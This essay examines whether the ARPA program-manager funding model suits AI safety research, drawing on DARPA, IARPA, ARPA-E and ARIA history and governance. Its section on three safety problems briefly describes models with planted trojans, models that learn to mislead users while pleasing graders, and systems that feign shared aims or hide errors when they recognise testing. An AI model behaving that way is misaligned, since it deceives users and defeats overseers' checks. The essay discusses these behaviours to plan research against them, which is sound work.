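# The ARPA program-manager model as a way to fund AI safety research

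## What an ARPA-style agency is and how it differs from other research funders

An ARPA-style agency is a public body that funds research through programs with an end date. It hires an expert, called a program manager, for a few years and gives that person a budget. The program manager chooses a technical goal, picks the teams that will pursue it, called performers, and can stop funding those that fall behind. This approach is called the ARPA model, after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958 and which is now called DARPA.

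ARPA-style agencies in the United States and Britain now fund research on AI safety, a loosely defined field. Some of this work is close to ordinary security and reliability engineering. Researchers try to keep AI models working when someone manipulates their inputs or training data (adversarial robustness), detect hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off (trojans), or prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification (formal verification). Other researchers study how people can keep directing systems that may become more capable than humans. They work on training such systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, noticing when the systems don't, and limiting the damage if nobody notices. Interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does, is useful across the field. A funder can set a pass mark for a trojan detector far more easily than for a claim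 that a very capable system will stay under human direction.

### From Sputnik to ARIA

The Defense Department created ARPA by directive in February 1958, partly in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The department also wanted to fund promising ideas that would take longer to develop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), an overview written for Congress. It kept the new agency separate from the military services' research arms, so ARPA could back work that no service had asked for. "Defense" was added to the name in 1972. By then the agency was funding the network that grew into the internet, and such successes are a large part of why other governments copied the agency.

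DARPA runs no laboratories. In fiscal year 2020, 62% of its research money went to industry and 18% to universities. DARPA reports a budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026 and a presidential request of $5.039 billion for 2027. The Congressional Research Service counted 100 program managers in 2021, on a staff of a little over 200. DARPA reported roughly 250 active programs on *Our Research*, a page archived in 2016. If those counts still hold, a typical manager oversees two or three programs and about $40 million a year.

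The first copy of DARPA that matters here is the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which began work in 2007. According to IARPA's *Our Mission*, the intelligence agencies wanted the kind of edge that DARPA had long given the military. IARPA's funding was secret from the start. Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008) reported only that it was less than DARPA's, which was then $3 billion. ARPA-E, inside the US Department of Energy, followed in 2009 and applies the model to energy technology.

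IARPA's position has shifted lately because its parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has been shrinking and reorganizing. In 2026 ODNI lists IARPA as part of its Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, next to groups that handle trade, sanctions and foreign investment. That July the acting intelligence chief announced a 30% cut in ODNI's staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). IARPA is still operating. In April IARPA (2026) released five AI-focused programs under a framework meant to deliver technology faster. In September it was taking submissions to a new "Solutions Marketplace", open until July 2027, where agencies can browse pre-vetted offers from companies (Host, 2026, *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*). Both efforts favor technology that is nearly ready to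 use, which is a concern for anyone hoping that IARPA will fund long-range safety research.

Britain's version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was set up under a 2022 act and opened in January 2023. Wikipedia's article *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* gives its first budget as about £800 million over five years and the government's commitment for 2025 to 2029 as at least £1 billion. The science ministry, DSIT, allocated it £184 million for 2025/26, a small fraction of DARPA's budget but nearly three times the £66 million that the ministry gave the AI Security Institute, the government's body for studying risks from advanced AI. ARIA calls its program managers Programme Directors. Its corporate plan, ARIA (2025), announced a second cohort of eight, and by August 2026 its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, was inviting applications for a third cohort in *Become an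 ARIA Programme Director*.

Program managers at ARPA-style agencies serve short terms, and at DARPA the terms seem to be getting shorter. In 2021, the Congressional Research Service reported that DARPA managers generally stayed three to five years, with a maximum of six. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* now gives the term as two years, with a possible extension to four. ARIA's directors join for three years, according to ARIA's *Our team*, and ARIA has advertised the post with a possible extension. The official figures for IARPA conflict. A 2026 ODNI job posting describes terms of three to five years but sets the appointment at two years plus at most one more. IARPA's programs have usually run for three to five years, so a manager who spends the first year designing one and must leave after the third will not be there when it ends.

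### The life of a program

A program often begins as a pitch in its future manager's job application. DARPA and IARPA both ask applicants to propose a program by answering the Heilmeier questions, a checklist named after George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the mid-1970s. IARPA's candidates have two pages to explain what they are trying to do, how people do it now and where that falls short, what is new in their approach, why it might work now, what difference success would make, and how much time and money the program would take. In the same two pages, they describe the "mid-term and final exams", the tests that would show whether the program is working. IARPA has made it a rule to start a program only when it has both a powerful idea and an exceptional person to manage it.

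Once hired, the manager develops the pitch into a program thesis, a document that sets out the goal, the case that the goal has become achievable, and a division of the work into parts called technical areas. If the idea is still too undeveloped, DARPA can fund a "seedling", a small early project meant to move it from disbelief to "mere doubt". The manager must then persuade the head of their technical office and the agency's director to approve the program before it can start.

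The agency then issues an open call for proposals, and this stage can move quickly. DARPA posted the solicitation for *Protein ENGineering (PENG)* (2026) on August 7 and briefed prospective applicants three days later. Short abstracts were due on August 24 and full proposals, tentatively, on October 19, so teams had a little over ten weeks from the posting to final submission. The program manager leads the selection and may consult outside reviewers but doesn't have to. DARPA can also sign agreements that fall outside the government's procurement regulations, which attracts companies that would not otherwise seek federal work.

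The research then runs in phases, with milestones that the manager set before the start. Each phase ends with a go/no-go decision to continue, change or stop the work. At IARPA, the evidence for that decision is supposed to come from people other than the funded researchers. A briefing by IARPA (2017) includes independent testing in the agency's standard method, along with measurable goals and the involvement of intelligence agencies from start to finish. A test and evaluation team builds the tests and scores the results. This separation matters because researchers who design their own tests tend, even without any dishonesty, to design ones they can pass.

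A program's funding ends after three to five years, and its results should pass to an agency, company or community that will use and maintain them, a step called transition. IARPA does not deploy technology itself, and DARPA leaves implementation to partners. The hand-over has to happen while the program is still running. DARPA warns on its archived page that the managers and support teams of finished programs "may no longer be available to answer questions about their work".

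### Authority, deadlines and failure

DARPA credits its record to four things: trust in its managers, their limited tenure, a sense of mission, and a tolerance of failure. A sense of mission is hard to legislate, but the other three are closer to rules that a new agency can write down. They also make each other easier to accept. An agency can risk giving one person so much discretion because that person will leave in a few years, and it can tolerate failures because the manager can stop failing projects early.

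The argument for giving program managers this authority is that committees are bad at backing unusual ideas. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, argued in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) that putting experts in a room together is among the worst ways to decide on funding. A single manager with a budget can fund a project that a panel would score poorly, and can move the money if the project goes badly. The agency's leadership still has to agree before a project starts or stops.

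Managers and programs have separate deadlines. DARPA prints each manager's leaving date on their badge, and the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) says no one stays long enough to build an empire. According to ARIA (2026), the time limit forces directors to drop projects that aren't working. But critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say high turnover weakens DARPA's institutional memory, so it sometimes pays for the same work twice.

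Many DARPA projects have failed. In the 1970s the agency paid for research on using telepathy for espionage. An experimental hypersonic vehicle exploded in 2011, nine minutes into a planned half-hour flight, and a rocket-launching contest closed in 2020 without a winner. IARPA accepts a failure if the work was technically sound, the management was honest and someone has fully documented the results. Documentation matters because it lets the next team learn from the failure. Politicians can be less tolerant. In 2003 Congress restricted DARPA's Total Information Awareness program, a plan to find terrorists by mining a huge database, more because of what it might do to Americans' privacy than because of doubts about the technology. A safety program that handles dangerous capabilities could run into similar trouble.

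### One proposal, three funders

Suppose four university researchers think they can build a lie detector for chatbots, software that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers that conflict with the model's stored information.

They might first apply for a peer-reviewed grant, say from the US National Science Foundation. Officials there generally inherit the funding programs they run, must send proposals to a panel of reviewers, and choose mainly by the panel's ranking. So the four write for their peers, stressing earlier results and promising a plan that looks feasible. If the panel ranks them high enough, they get a few years of support and considerable freedom to pursue unexpected results, which is the main merit of a grant. They will publish what they find, but they will probably test the detector on models they picked themselves, and nobody has the job of comparing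 it with a rival group's detector or finding it a user.

At an ARPA-style agency, a program manager chooses the goal before researchers submit proposals. In this case, the manager has decided that detecting lies in language models is worth several years and tens of millions of dollars, and has set a target of perhaps 95% of lies caught, with one false alarm in a hundred, on models the teams have never seen. The four researchers bid to work on one technical area. If they win, they share the program with competitors, and every few months a test and evaluation team runs all the detectors on fresh models. After eighteen months, the manager may end their contract or continue it on condition that they combine their method with another team's. They have less freedom than under the grant, but they get a hard test and a manager whose job includes finding someone to use the result. The program's success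 depends on choosing the right target. If the lies that testers plant in their models are unlike those that models produce on their own, the program can reach 95% without solving the real problem.

The third route is for the four to take jobs at an AI company. A research lead there could approve the project in an afternoon, without a call for proposals or a review panel. They would work on the company's newest models, including unreleased ones, with computing power that few universities can match. If their detector worked, it could go straight into the system that monitors those models in use. For this problem, that access may be more valuable than anything an outside funder can offer. But the company can reassign the team the week before a big release. It decides whether to publish, so its rivals may never get the method, and it usually evaluates its own work. An agency could invite such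 a company into its program, as a performer or as a supplier of models to test. It would have to persuade the company to join, because an agency that works through contracts can't force anyone to sign one.

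## Deciding whether a safety problem suits the model

A lie detector for chatbots is a reasonable candidate for an ARPA-style program, but many other safety problems aren't. A funder that checks whether a problem suits the model before hiring a program manager can save several years and tens of millions of dollars.

### What makes a problem suitable

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) give the fullest account of where the model works. They propose that it suits mission-driven research on early-stage technologies, in fields where it is hard to find money or users for good ideas.

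A mission here means a practical aim outside science that is definite enough for a program manager to decide which results count. "Stop attackers from taking over a military drone through its software" is a mission because the manager can judge each result by whether it makes the attack harder, whereas "understand neural networks" is a field of study.

"Early stage" refers to a technology's position on an S-curve, which plots its performance against the total effort people have put into it. Gains are often slow while researchers work out the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. Azoulay and colleagues have in mind technologies near the bottom of the curve, where a few years of concentrated funding might start the period of fast gains. Further up, companies can see the gains coming and will often pay for them. Placing a technology on the curve requires knowing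 what better performance would be, which matters a great deal for AI safety.

The remaining condition is an inefficient innovation system, in which valuable work goes unfunded or unused for reasons unrelated to its merit. A company may hold back because its rivals would get most of the benefit. Reviewers may mark down a proposal because it is unfamiliar, or two agencies may each think the work belongs to the other. ARPA-E, the energy agency, calls such openings "white space". The term covers both ideas that hardly anyone has explored and gaps left by other funders, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), a review that Congress ordered.

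One of ARPA-E's first programs, on batteries for electric cars, met all of these conditions. When it opened in 2010, a lithium-ion battery system typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*). Applicants had to aim for $250 or less, and for set targets on energy per kilogram and per liter. ARPA-E put up $35 million and funded ten teams. Private money was scarce because venture capitalists had recently pulled out of clean energy after poor returns (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*).

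These conditions are a hypothesis. Testing them would require comparing programs that met them with programs that didn't, but researchers have so far studied a more basic question, whether ARPA-style agencies get better results than other funders.

### Why DARPA's successes prove little

DARPA's successes are real, but a list of them is weak evidence for the method that produced them. People who favor the model usually rely on this record, especially the internet.

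Part of the problem is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that lasted. Suppose an agency has run 1,000 programs and ten of them changed the world. To judge whether that is a good rate, you would need to know what happened to the other 990 and what a different funder would have achieved with the same money. No public register lists the outcome of every DARPA program. People remember the agency's failures, such as the telepathy research, mainly when they make good stories, and a program that produced a few reports and no product leaves little record.

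Even a complete list would not show what would have happened without DARPA. The internet moves data by packet switching, which breaks messages into small blocks and sends each one separately. Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation and Donald Davies at Britain's National Physical Laboratory each worked out this method in the 1960s, independently of ARPA's network. Someone else would probably have built a large packet network, though perhaps years later or in a form that fewer people could join. DARPA's contribution is the difference between that history and the real one, but nobody can observe the history that didn't happen. The Pentagon was also a ready, wealthy buyer for many of DARPA's inventions. We can't tell from the record how much of the benefit came from choosing research well and how much came from having a military that would pay to develop and deploy the results.

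The battery program has the same problem. Batteries now cost far less than its $250 target, but Grist, an environmental news site, credits the fall in battery and solar prices to China's huge investment in manufacturing.

Failures can also be misleading. Grist counts the geothermal company Fervo, which had ARPA-E's support as early as 2019 and went public in 2026, among the agency's successes. By contrast, Natron, which used ARPA-E money to develop sodium-ion batteries, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024 and shut down the next year. Grist attributes the shutdown to investors losing interest in electric vehicles after Donald Trump's re-election. If so, it is poor evidence about the chemistry or the person who chose to fund it.

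### What the studies of ARPA-E found

ARPA-E is easier to study than DARPA because it asks outside experts to score every proposal and then lets its program managers overrule them. That leaves a record of what a conventional agency would probably have funded.

Goldstein and Kearney used this record to examine 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, which had three reviews each on average. For each program, they ranked the proposals by average score and drew a line at the number that ARPA-E funded. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% came from below the line. The managers gave some weight to the reviews, since choices unrelated to the scores would have put about 69% below the line. Among proposals with the same average, they tended to choose the ones that reviewers disagreed about, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

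The projects from below the line did about as well as the others. Across all 165, which cost $393 million, three-quarters had led to a publication, a patent application or some commercial step such as private investment, and 8% had led to all three. This should reassure anyone who fears that letting one manager choose projects will waste public money. But it doesn't show that the managers chose better than the reviewers would have, because ARPA-E never funded the proposals that reviewers rated highly and managers rejected, so nobody knows what those would have produced. A follow-up of a few years is also too short to catch the rare breakthrough that is supposed to justify the risk. The paper also discloses that Kearney is an investor with a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies.

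In their 2020 study, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues looked for an effect of ARPA-E awards on companies, using data on 1,287 young American clean-technology firms, 25 of which won awards in 2010. They compared firms of similar age, in the same line of business, with similar earlier patents and venture capital. The ARPA-E firms later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of the others, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3.2 times.

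Two other comparisons strengthen that result. Firms that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged patented no more than the average, so inventive firms weren't simply more likely to apply. Firms with awards from another Energy Department office showed no advantage either, so public money alone doesn't seem to account for the difference. But ARPA-E's managers may just be good at spotting inventive companies. Before the award, 56% of the winners had raised venture capital, against 18% of the rejected firms. The analysis adjusts for that gap but can't adjust for whatever else a manager noticed when reading a proposal or meeting a team.

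Goldstein and colleagues found no clear difference between the winners and similar firms that had never applied in venture capital raised by 2017, survival to 2019, or the chance of being bought or listed on a stock exchange. With only 25 firms, the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on venture capital could be anywhere from a 30% reduction to a fivefold increase. The winners did much better than the rejected applicants, but that is encouraging only if the two groups started out equally promising. An ARPA-E spokesperson told Physics Today that the study had left out startups that grew from university research.

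According to the summary of the National Academies' 2017 review, about half of ARPA-E's projects had published in peer-reviewed journals, 13% had obtained patents and a quarter had attracted follow-on funding. The committee saw no sign that the agency was failing. But ARPA-E had only six years of history, in an industry where a new technology can take decades to reach the market, and the committee judged a full cost-benefit analysis infeasible with the available data. It urged ARPA-E to track funding recipients for at least ten years after their funding ended.

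A second review came out in August 2026. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, the National Academies' own announcement, reports that companies with ARPA-E awards gained more patents and follow-on funding than unsuccessful applicants (Lowry, 2026). By then ARPA-E had provided $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026). Those projects had produced at least 173 companies, which had raised a further $15.2 billion from private investors, according to *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026). According to Grist, about 40% of grants had a "crowding in" effect, meaning that other companies took up a technology once an ARPA-E project had shown it was feasible.

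Those large sums include all the money that arrived after an award, and some of these companies would have raised it anyway. The National Academies (2026) state that ARPA-E also paid for the review, although Congress ordered it and an independent committee wrote it. The review adds a longer record and many more companies, but comparing winners with losers still can't fully separate the effect of ARPA-E's help from the effect of its choice of winners.

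The most useful recent result for a safety funder may be evidence that targeted grants draw researchers toward the funder's topic. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared the publications of researchers who won grants from the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation with those of similar researchers who didn't. After the award, the winners' work moved closer to the topic of the grant. ARPA-E had the largest effect, and broad calls for proposals had a smaller one. Some winners may have already been planning to change direction. Still, if a targeted program can attract battery chemists from neighboring fields, it might attract cryptographers and verification experts to AI safety.

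This evidence comes from one agency in one industry, and Goldstein worked on both of the main studies. It also relies on patents and investment, which are poor measures of a safety program. A free trojan detector that every AI company uses would be worth more than a patented one that only its owner can use. Goldstein warned in a University of Cambridge announcement that there was no evidence the model would suit a fund for general science and technology. So a funder can't assume the model will work for safety, and has to make the case for each problem separately.

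### Three safety problems compared

Verifying security-critical software suits the model well. An attacker who finds one flaw in a helicopter's flight software may be able to take control of the aircraft, so the mission is clear. Progress is also easy to measure by how much code engineers can prove correct, how strong the proven properties are, and how much labor the proofs take.

When DARPA began its HACMS program on secure vehicle software in 2012, the technology was near the bottom of its S-curve. A few years earlier, an Australian team had completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. This showed that the method was feasible, but the proof had taken years of expert work, which made the method far too expensive for most uses. Ordinary funding had also left a gap. Sellers have little reason to spend heavily on proofs because buyers can't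 easily see how secure a product is, and academics earn more credit for a new proof technique than for the long job of verifying a whole working system.

The case for a new program of this kind is weaker now. AI models can write long machine-checked proofs, so costs are falling and companies have more reason to do the work themselves. A program manager starting today would do better to choose a part that is still hard, such as writing specifications that capture what users need. If a specification leaves out a danger, the software can be provably correct and still cause harm. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification of good behavior for a chatbot.

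**Detecting hidden behavior in a model.** Whether this problem suits the ARPA model depends on how the behavior got there. Detecting a trojan that an attacker planted does suit it. A government agency that buys a model from an outside supplier needs to know whether someone has sabotaged it, and a program can be built around that need. Testers can plant trojans in some models, leave others clean and ask performers to tell them apart. Since the testers know the right answers, they can count missed trojans and false alarms. The technology was also young when IARPA started its TrojAI program in 2019, because researchers had shown how to plant trojans in image-recognition networks only about two years before. And the seller of a model has little reason to fund a search that might show its product is compromised.

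The fit is worse for behavior that nobody planted. A model might learn during training to give answers that please its graders and mislead its users. If a detector then finds nothing, the model may be honest or the detector may have missed the problem, and researchers have no known answer to check against. They can test detectors on models trained to misbehave on purpose, but, as with the lie detector, they can't be sure that planted faults resemble natural ones. A program could study that resemblance, for instance by checking whether detectors that succeed on planted behavior also find flaws that turn up later in models already in use.

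AI companies already pay for some of this research, because hidden faults can embarrass them. The funding gaps are in work that no single company has much reason to do, such as comparing detectors across rival companies' models or building tests that outsiders can trust.

**Ensuring that a system more capable than people shares their aims.** Many safety researchers worry about this problem most, but as it stands it is a poor fit for the ARPA model. Suppose two teams each claim to have trained a system that shares human aims. A system that only pretends to share them could behave in tests exactly like one that does, and a system more capable than its testers may recognize that it is being tested. A program manager would have no sound basis for continuing one team's funding and ending the other's.

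For the same reason, nobody can place the technology on an S-curve. Current training methods make today's models more helpful and obedient. That progress could continue until models reliably share people's aims, or it could level off once people can no longer judge the models' work. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and a few more years of improvement on current models might not settle it.

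Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, since customers won't pay for models that don't. They have weaker reasons to guard against a failure that would appear only in much more capable systems, particularly if the harm would fall on everyone and the delay from preventing it would help a competitor. The market therefore underfunds this work, which is the kind of gap ARPA-style agencies exist to fill, but the problem lacks the measurable target that such an agency needs.

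A program manager can get around this by taking on a smaller problem, such as how well people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Experimenters choose questions they know the answers to, have non-experts check the model's answers, and count how many errors the non-experts catch. This produces a score that researchers can try to improve. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program instead initially sought mathematical guarantees about what a system does, which don't require anyone to establish its goals.

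Solving the smaller problems may not solve the large one. Supervisors might catch every error that a model makes by accident and still miss the ones it deliberately hides. The program manager should therefore state in the program thesis which part of the larger problem would remain if the program met all its targets. That part is probably better suited to ordinary grants, or to a seedling project in which researchers look for something measurable.

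### Objections

The most serious objection is that safety has no agreed measure. Defenders of the model can reply that ARPA-E has a similar problem. The 2017 review concluded that no one could yet robustly measure how far the agency's work had advanced its legal goals, which include energy security and lower emissions. ARPA-E still ran a battery program with a target price. A program needs a measure of its own technical progress, and it can have one even when its effect on the world is uncertain. This reply works for software verification and planted trojans, but not for shared aims, where the technical measure itself is missing. A funder could pay researchers to develop one, but it should then describe and judge the program as a measurement program.

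A second complaint is that safety has no single customer like the military. ARPA-E is a useful comparison because it also develops technology that private companies must choose to buy. The early startups it backed were unusually inventive but commercially average, which is consistent with the model being better at producing inventions than at getting them used. The 2026 review recommended raising the budget of SCALEUP, which helps former awardees get closer to market, from roughly $40 million a year to $120 million. A safety program should expect a similar weakness and plan for it.

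Safety has one advantage over energy here. A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a method could reach most users of such models if only a few companies adopted it. But a few refusals could also leave the method unused. This risk is lower for software verification and trojan detection, since governments themselves need secure software and untampered models.

Companies also own the most capable models and can decline to share them. This hardly affects software verification, and researchers studying trojans can learn a lot from openly available models. But lack of access could severely limit research on systems more capable than people, so a program manager should get companies to agree to provide it before calling for proposals.

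## Choosing a program manager and holding them to account

The leadership of an ARPA-style agency sets strategy through hiring. Two former DARPA directors, Arati Prabhakar and Stefanie Tompkins, explained this to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's inquiry *Financing and scaling UK science and technology* (2025). The director looks at the country's needs and at what science is making possible, hires people to match, and then relies on them to propose programs. Tompkins, for instance, recruited DARPA's first program manager with a doctorate in anthropology because she saw a use for the social sciences in national security that social scientists had missed. An agency that hires a cryptographer to work on AI safety will get a different program from one that hires a psychologist, even if both hires receive the same instructions.

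### What the manager decides

A DARPA manager needs the director's approval to start a program and to set its size. When Prabhakar was director, from 2012 to 2017, programs ranged from about $20 million over five years to nearly $500 million for one involving satellites. Within those limits, the manager decides which researchers to consult, how to divide the work, what to require of applicants and which teams to fund. DARPA has only two levels of management, the office directors and the director. Tompkins told the peers that DARPA can immediately settle questions that would have to go up three to five levels elsewhere in government.

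Directors also influence programs informally. Prabhakar recalled a new manager who was excited about meeting an immediate Air Force need. She asked him how that would change national security and pressed him to treat it as a step toward something bigger. The director of a safety program could ask what an AI developer would do differently if the program succeeded.

ARIA works similarly, according to evidence its leaders gave for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). A director publishes a program thesis, invites comments, and then asks for a budget and permission to launch. The chief executive approves the projects the director recommends. The director reviews each team every quarter and can move to end its work. Suraj Bramhavar, the first ARIA director to launch a program, decided within six months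 that two of his projects weren't what he had expected, and ARIA moved to shut them down.

It is less clear how much the approval stage filters out. Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, told MPs he had feared that the first eight directors might produce only four programs, but each of them had produced one. ARIA may have hired well, or it may have been reluctant to turn down someone it had just recruited. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, expected to reject at least one of the next six or seven.

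Ordinary government rules would make much of this impossible. US law lets DARPA hire scientists and engineers outside the usual civil-service procedures, and universities can lend it staff, who keep their university posts. DARPA also relies on "other transactions", which are agreements outside the procurement regulations. Its contracting staff matter as much as its legal powers. Tompkins said DARPA told these staff that they had to pass their audits but didn't need an A+, because their main job was to help the technology advance.

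ARIA has unusual freedom over its budget. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency, so ARIA can draw money as needed without asking ministers or the Treasury to approve each program.

### How managers find ideas and build a field

*Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* gives the most detailed account of how managers use this freedom. For the study, first published in 2010, Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon University interviewed about fifty people, including DARPA managers, academics and company researchers. They had worked on four chip technologies that one DARPA office supported between 1992 and 2008.

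The managers seldom supplied the original idea. One described how he came to fund work on mixing germanium into silicon. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed him a graph suggesting that the mixture's electrical properties changed in a predictable way, but the graph had only two data points. The manager said two points weren't enough for a program and asked for a third. It arrived by fax the next day, and he sent the professor a small grant. He also called a researcher at IBM, learned that IBM was looking at the same effect, and gave him about $2 million.

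At that stage the manager may have been the only person who knew what each group was doing, since leading scientists tend to guard their early results. DARPA then made the groups present their work to one another at workshops, where two of the leading researchers, who had never published or patented anything together, heard each other's findings. Managers also had rivals compete. One paid IBM and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop competing chip designs, and both succeeded.

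DARPA's funding also helped researchers get money elsewhere. A manager said DARPA went back to Intel three or four times to insist that a project was important, until the matter reached Intel's board and the company set up a division for it. A professor told Fuchs that the National Science Foundation usually funded an idea after DARPA's support had made it respectable.

Program managers kept these habits after Tony Tether became director in 2001 and changed how DARPA funded research. He cut universities' share of its funding by nearly half, tied payments to go/no-go reviews, and often required established companies to lead the teams. Many computer scientists complained that the old DARPA was gone. But Fuchs found that the managers still scouted for ideas, connected researchers and vouched for new directions, though now mostly among companies. An agency that copies DARPA's rules without hiring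 people who work this way may miss much of what made DARPA effective.

A manager working on lie detectors for chatbots could follow the same steps. She might learn that two groups have unpublished results supporting the same conclusion, pay for a third test on a different model, and bring the groups together if the test succeeds.

Fuchs's study shows how managers build a field, but not whether they choose the right one, because its sample leaves out the failures. Two of the four technologies had already gone into mainstream production, and the other two looked important to the industry. A manager who connects everyone in a field may also narrow the range of work. One professor complained to Fuchs that the companies at a DARPA workshop were all talking to each other and all doing the same thing. In AI safety, where researchers disagree about which methods will matter, a manager could create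 a consensus too early.

### One person's judgment or a committee's

ARIA's experience suggests another reason to give managers discretion, besides committees' reluctance to back unusual ideas. A program needs projects that fit together, but reviewers tend to judge each proposal by itself. Gur described outside reviewers who couldn't understand why an ARIA director would pass over the most accomplished researcher in a field for a junior researcher whose idea was closer to what the program needed. If a panel ranked proposals for lie detectors, the top five might all rely on the same method and fail for the same reason. A manager could fund two of those and three less polished proposals that use other methods.

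But the manager's whole theory may be wrong. Suppose she believes that lying leaves a distinctive trace in a model's internal activity, and it doesn't. Then every team looking for that trace will fail. Funding several teams does guard against picking the wrong method. One manager told Fuchs that he had persuaded DARPA's director to fund six teams because, if he funded only four and they all failed, one of the two he left out might have succeeded. But more teams don't help when the goal they share is mistaken. ARIA publishes each thesis, which gives critics a chance to object, and tells new directors to develop at least one idea besides the one they arrived with. A large agency can also fund a second manager who disagrees with the first. A small one with a single safety program could at least pay a skeptic to attack the thesis before launch.

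Favoritism is harder to rule out, because the method depends on personal contacts. A startup founder told Fuchs that his company had talked to DARPA's managers about its project until they got excited and created a program in the field. That could be good scouting or an unfair head start. Conflict-of-interest rules, written reasons for each choice, and a separate team to score the results all help. The ARPA-E data is somewhat reassuring, because projects that managers chose against the reviewers' rankings did about as well as the others. That would be surprising if the managers had mainly been helping friends. Still, the data wouldn't reveal a manager who lets the same few groups shape every call for proposals. Publishing a list of the people consulted would make that easier to spot.

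Fuchs found that DARPA's working habits outlasted several directors, which partly answers the complaint that short terms weaken an agency's memory. But a habit of calling researchers is easier to pass on than the knowledge of why one team's method failed. ARIA recruits directors in groups, roughly every other year, so newcomers can learn from the previous group, but several people may leave at about the same time. A manager may also leave before the program ends, as happened at Safeguarded AI. The least expensive protection is a deputy who stays on and keeps a record of what the program tried and why it stopped.

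Finally, few people know both AI safety and program management, and AI companies can pay those people far more than a government can. The best reply is that agencies can teach program management. DARPA coaches its new managers and gives them contracting and legal staff. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, was a professor of programming languages before she started DARPA's HACMS program. ARIA also lets directors run programs outside their own fields. A vision scientist runs one on robotics, and a quantum physicist runs one on brain technology.

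This is less convincing for AI safety, where a newcomer may not know which impressive results tend to fail on other models. If the agency can't find both kinds of knowledge in one person, it should probably choose the scientist with good judgment and pair them with an experienced deputy. It should also expect conflicts of interest, because many of the best-informed candidates will have worked for AI companies or own shares in them.

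### The checks on ARIA

ARIA's founding Act refers to the agency's appetite for risk. Clifford told MPs that this helps ARIA deal with the National Audit Office, which examines public spending. ARIA still has to provide value for money, but Parliament intended it to do so through high-risk research, so a failed program isn't in itself evidence of waste.

The agency is also exempt from freedom of information law, which lets members of the public request official records. Gur said that ARIA doesn't treat the exemption as permission to work in secret. It publishes its theses, and it has also published the proposals and contracts for a controversial program on cooling the climate. But ARIA chooses what to disclose, and outsiders have no right to request the records a public body is least likely to volunteer, such as an embarrassing email or the records of a quietly abandoned project.

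The climate program also has an oversight committee of international experts. They can see all the information about its projects, they advised the chief executive on which to fund, and they may voice concerns publicly without permission, but they can't stop the work. Gur defended this limit by arguing that a committee with that power would become cautious and settle for what all its members could accept. That is a good reason to keep committees out of scientific choices, but a weaker reason to stop them from halting an experiment that could cause serious harm. A safety program that handles dangerous AI capabilities could let its committee halt a short list of hazardous activities and leave everything else to the manager.

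Parliament occasionally questions ARIA's leaders in public. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee held hearings in November 2024 and September 2026, and the Commons committee held one in September 2025. Parliament can't follow individual projects through hearings this far apart, but it can expose gaps in the rules.

At the Commons hearing, the MP Kit Malthouse asked what would stop a director from leaving to join an organization they had just funded. Gur replied that directors couldn't fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but that ARIA did not yet restrict where they went next. ARIA was drafting a policy that would make directors declare any job talks at once and withdraw from decisions about the prospective employer, and planned to put it to its board about four weeks later. A safety funder should have such a rule in the contract before its first manager starts,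 since an offer from an AI company could come at any time.

### The chair's job at Anthropic

ARIA's most serious conflict of interest so far involved its chair, Matt Clifford. In September 2026 he became managing director of international affairs at the AI company Anthropic and planned to keep his post at ARIA. His new job covered relations with governments outside North America, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026).

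The news became public on September 2. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" because ARIA spends public money on research, much of it related to AI. She asked how the government would protect confidence in ARIA's independence, and what assessment it had made before agreeing. She also asked what would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage through recusal (withdrawing from particular decisions).

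Clifford announced his resignation on September 7, saying he didn't want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, and Stan notes that the facts fit both accounts. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes Onwurah as saying "questions remain".

The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered for the government on September 18. His department took over responsibility for ARIA after the government disbanded the science ministry (covered in July by Saran, 2026, in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). McDonald (2026) said that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on July 31 and assessed them under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept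 ARIA's information from being used to the company's advantage.

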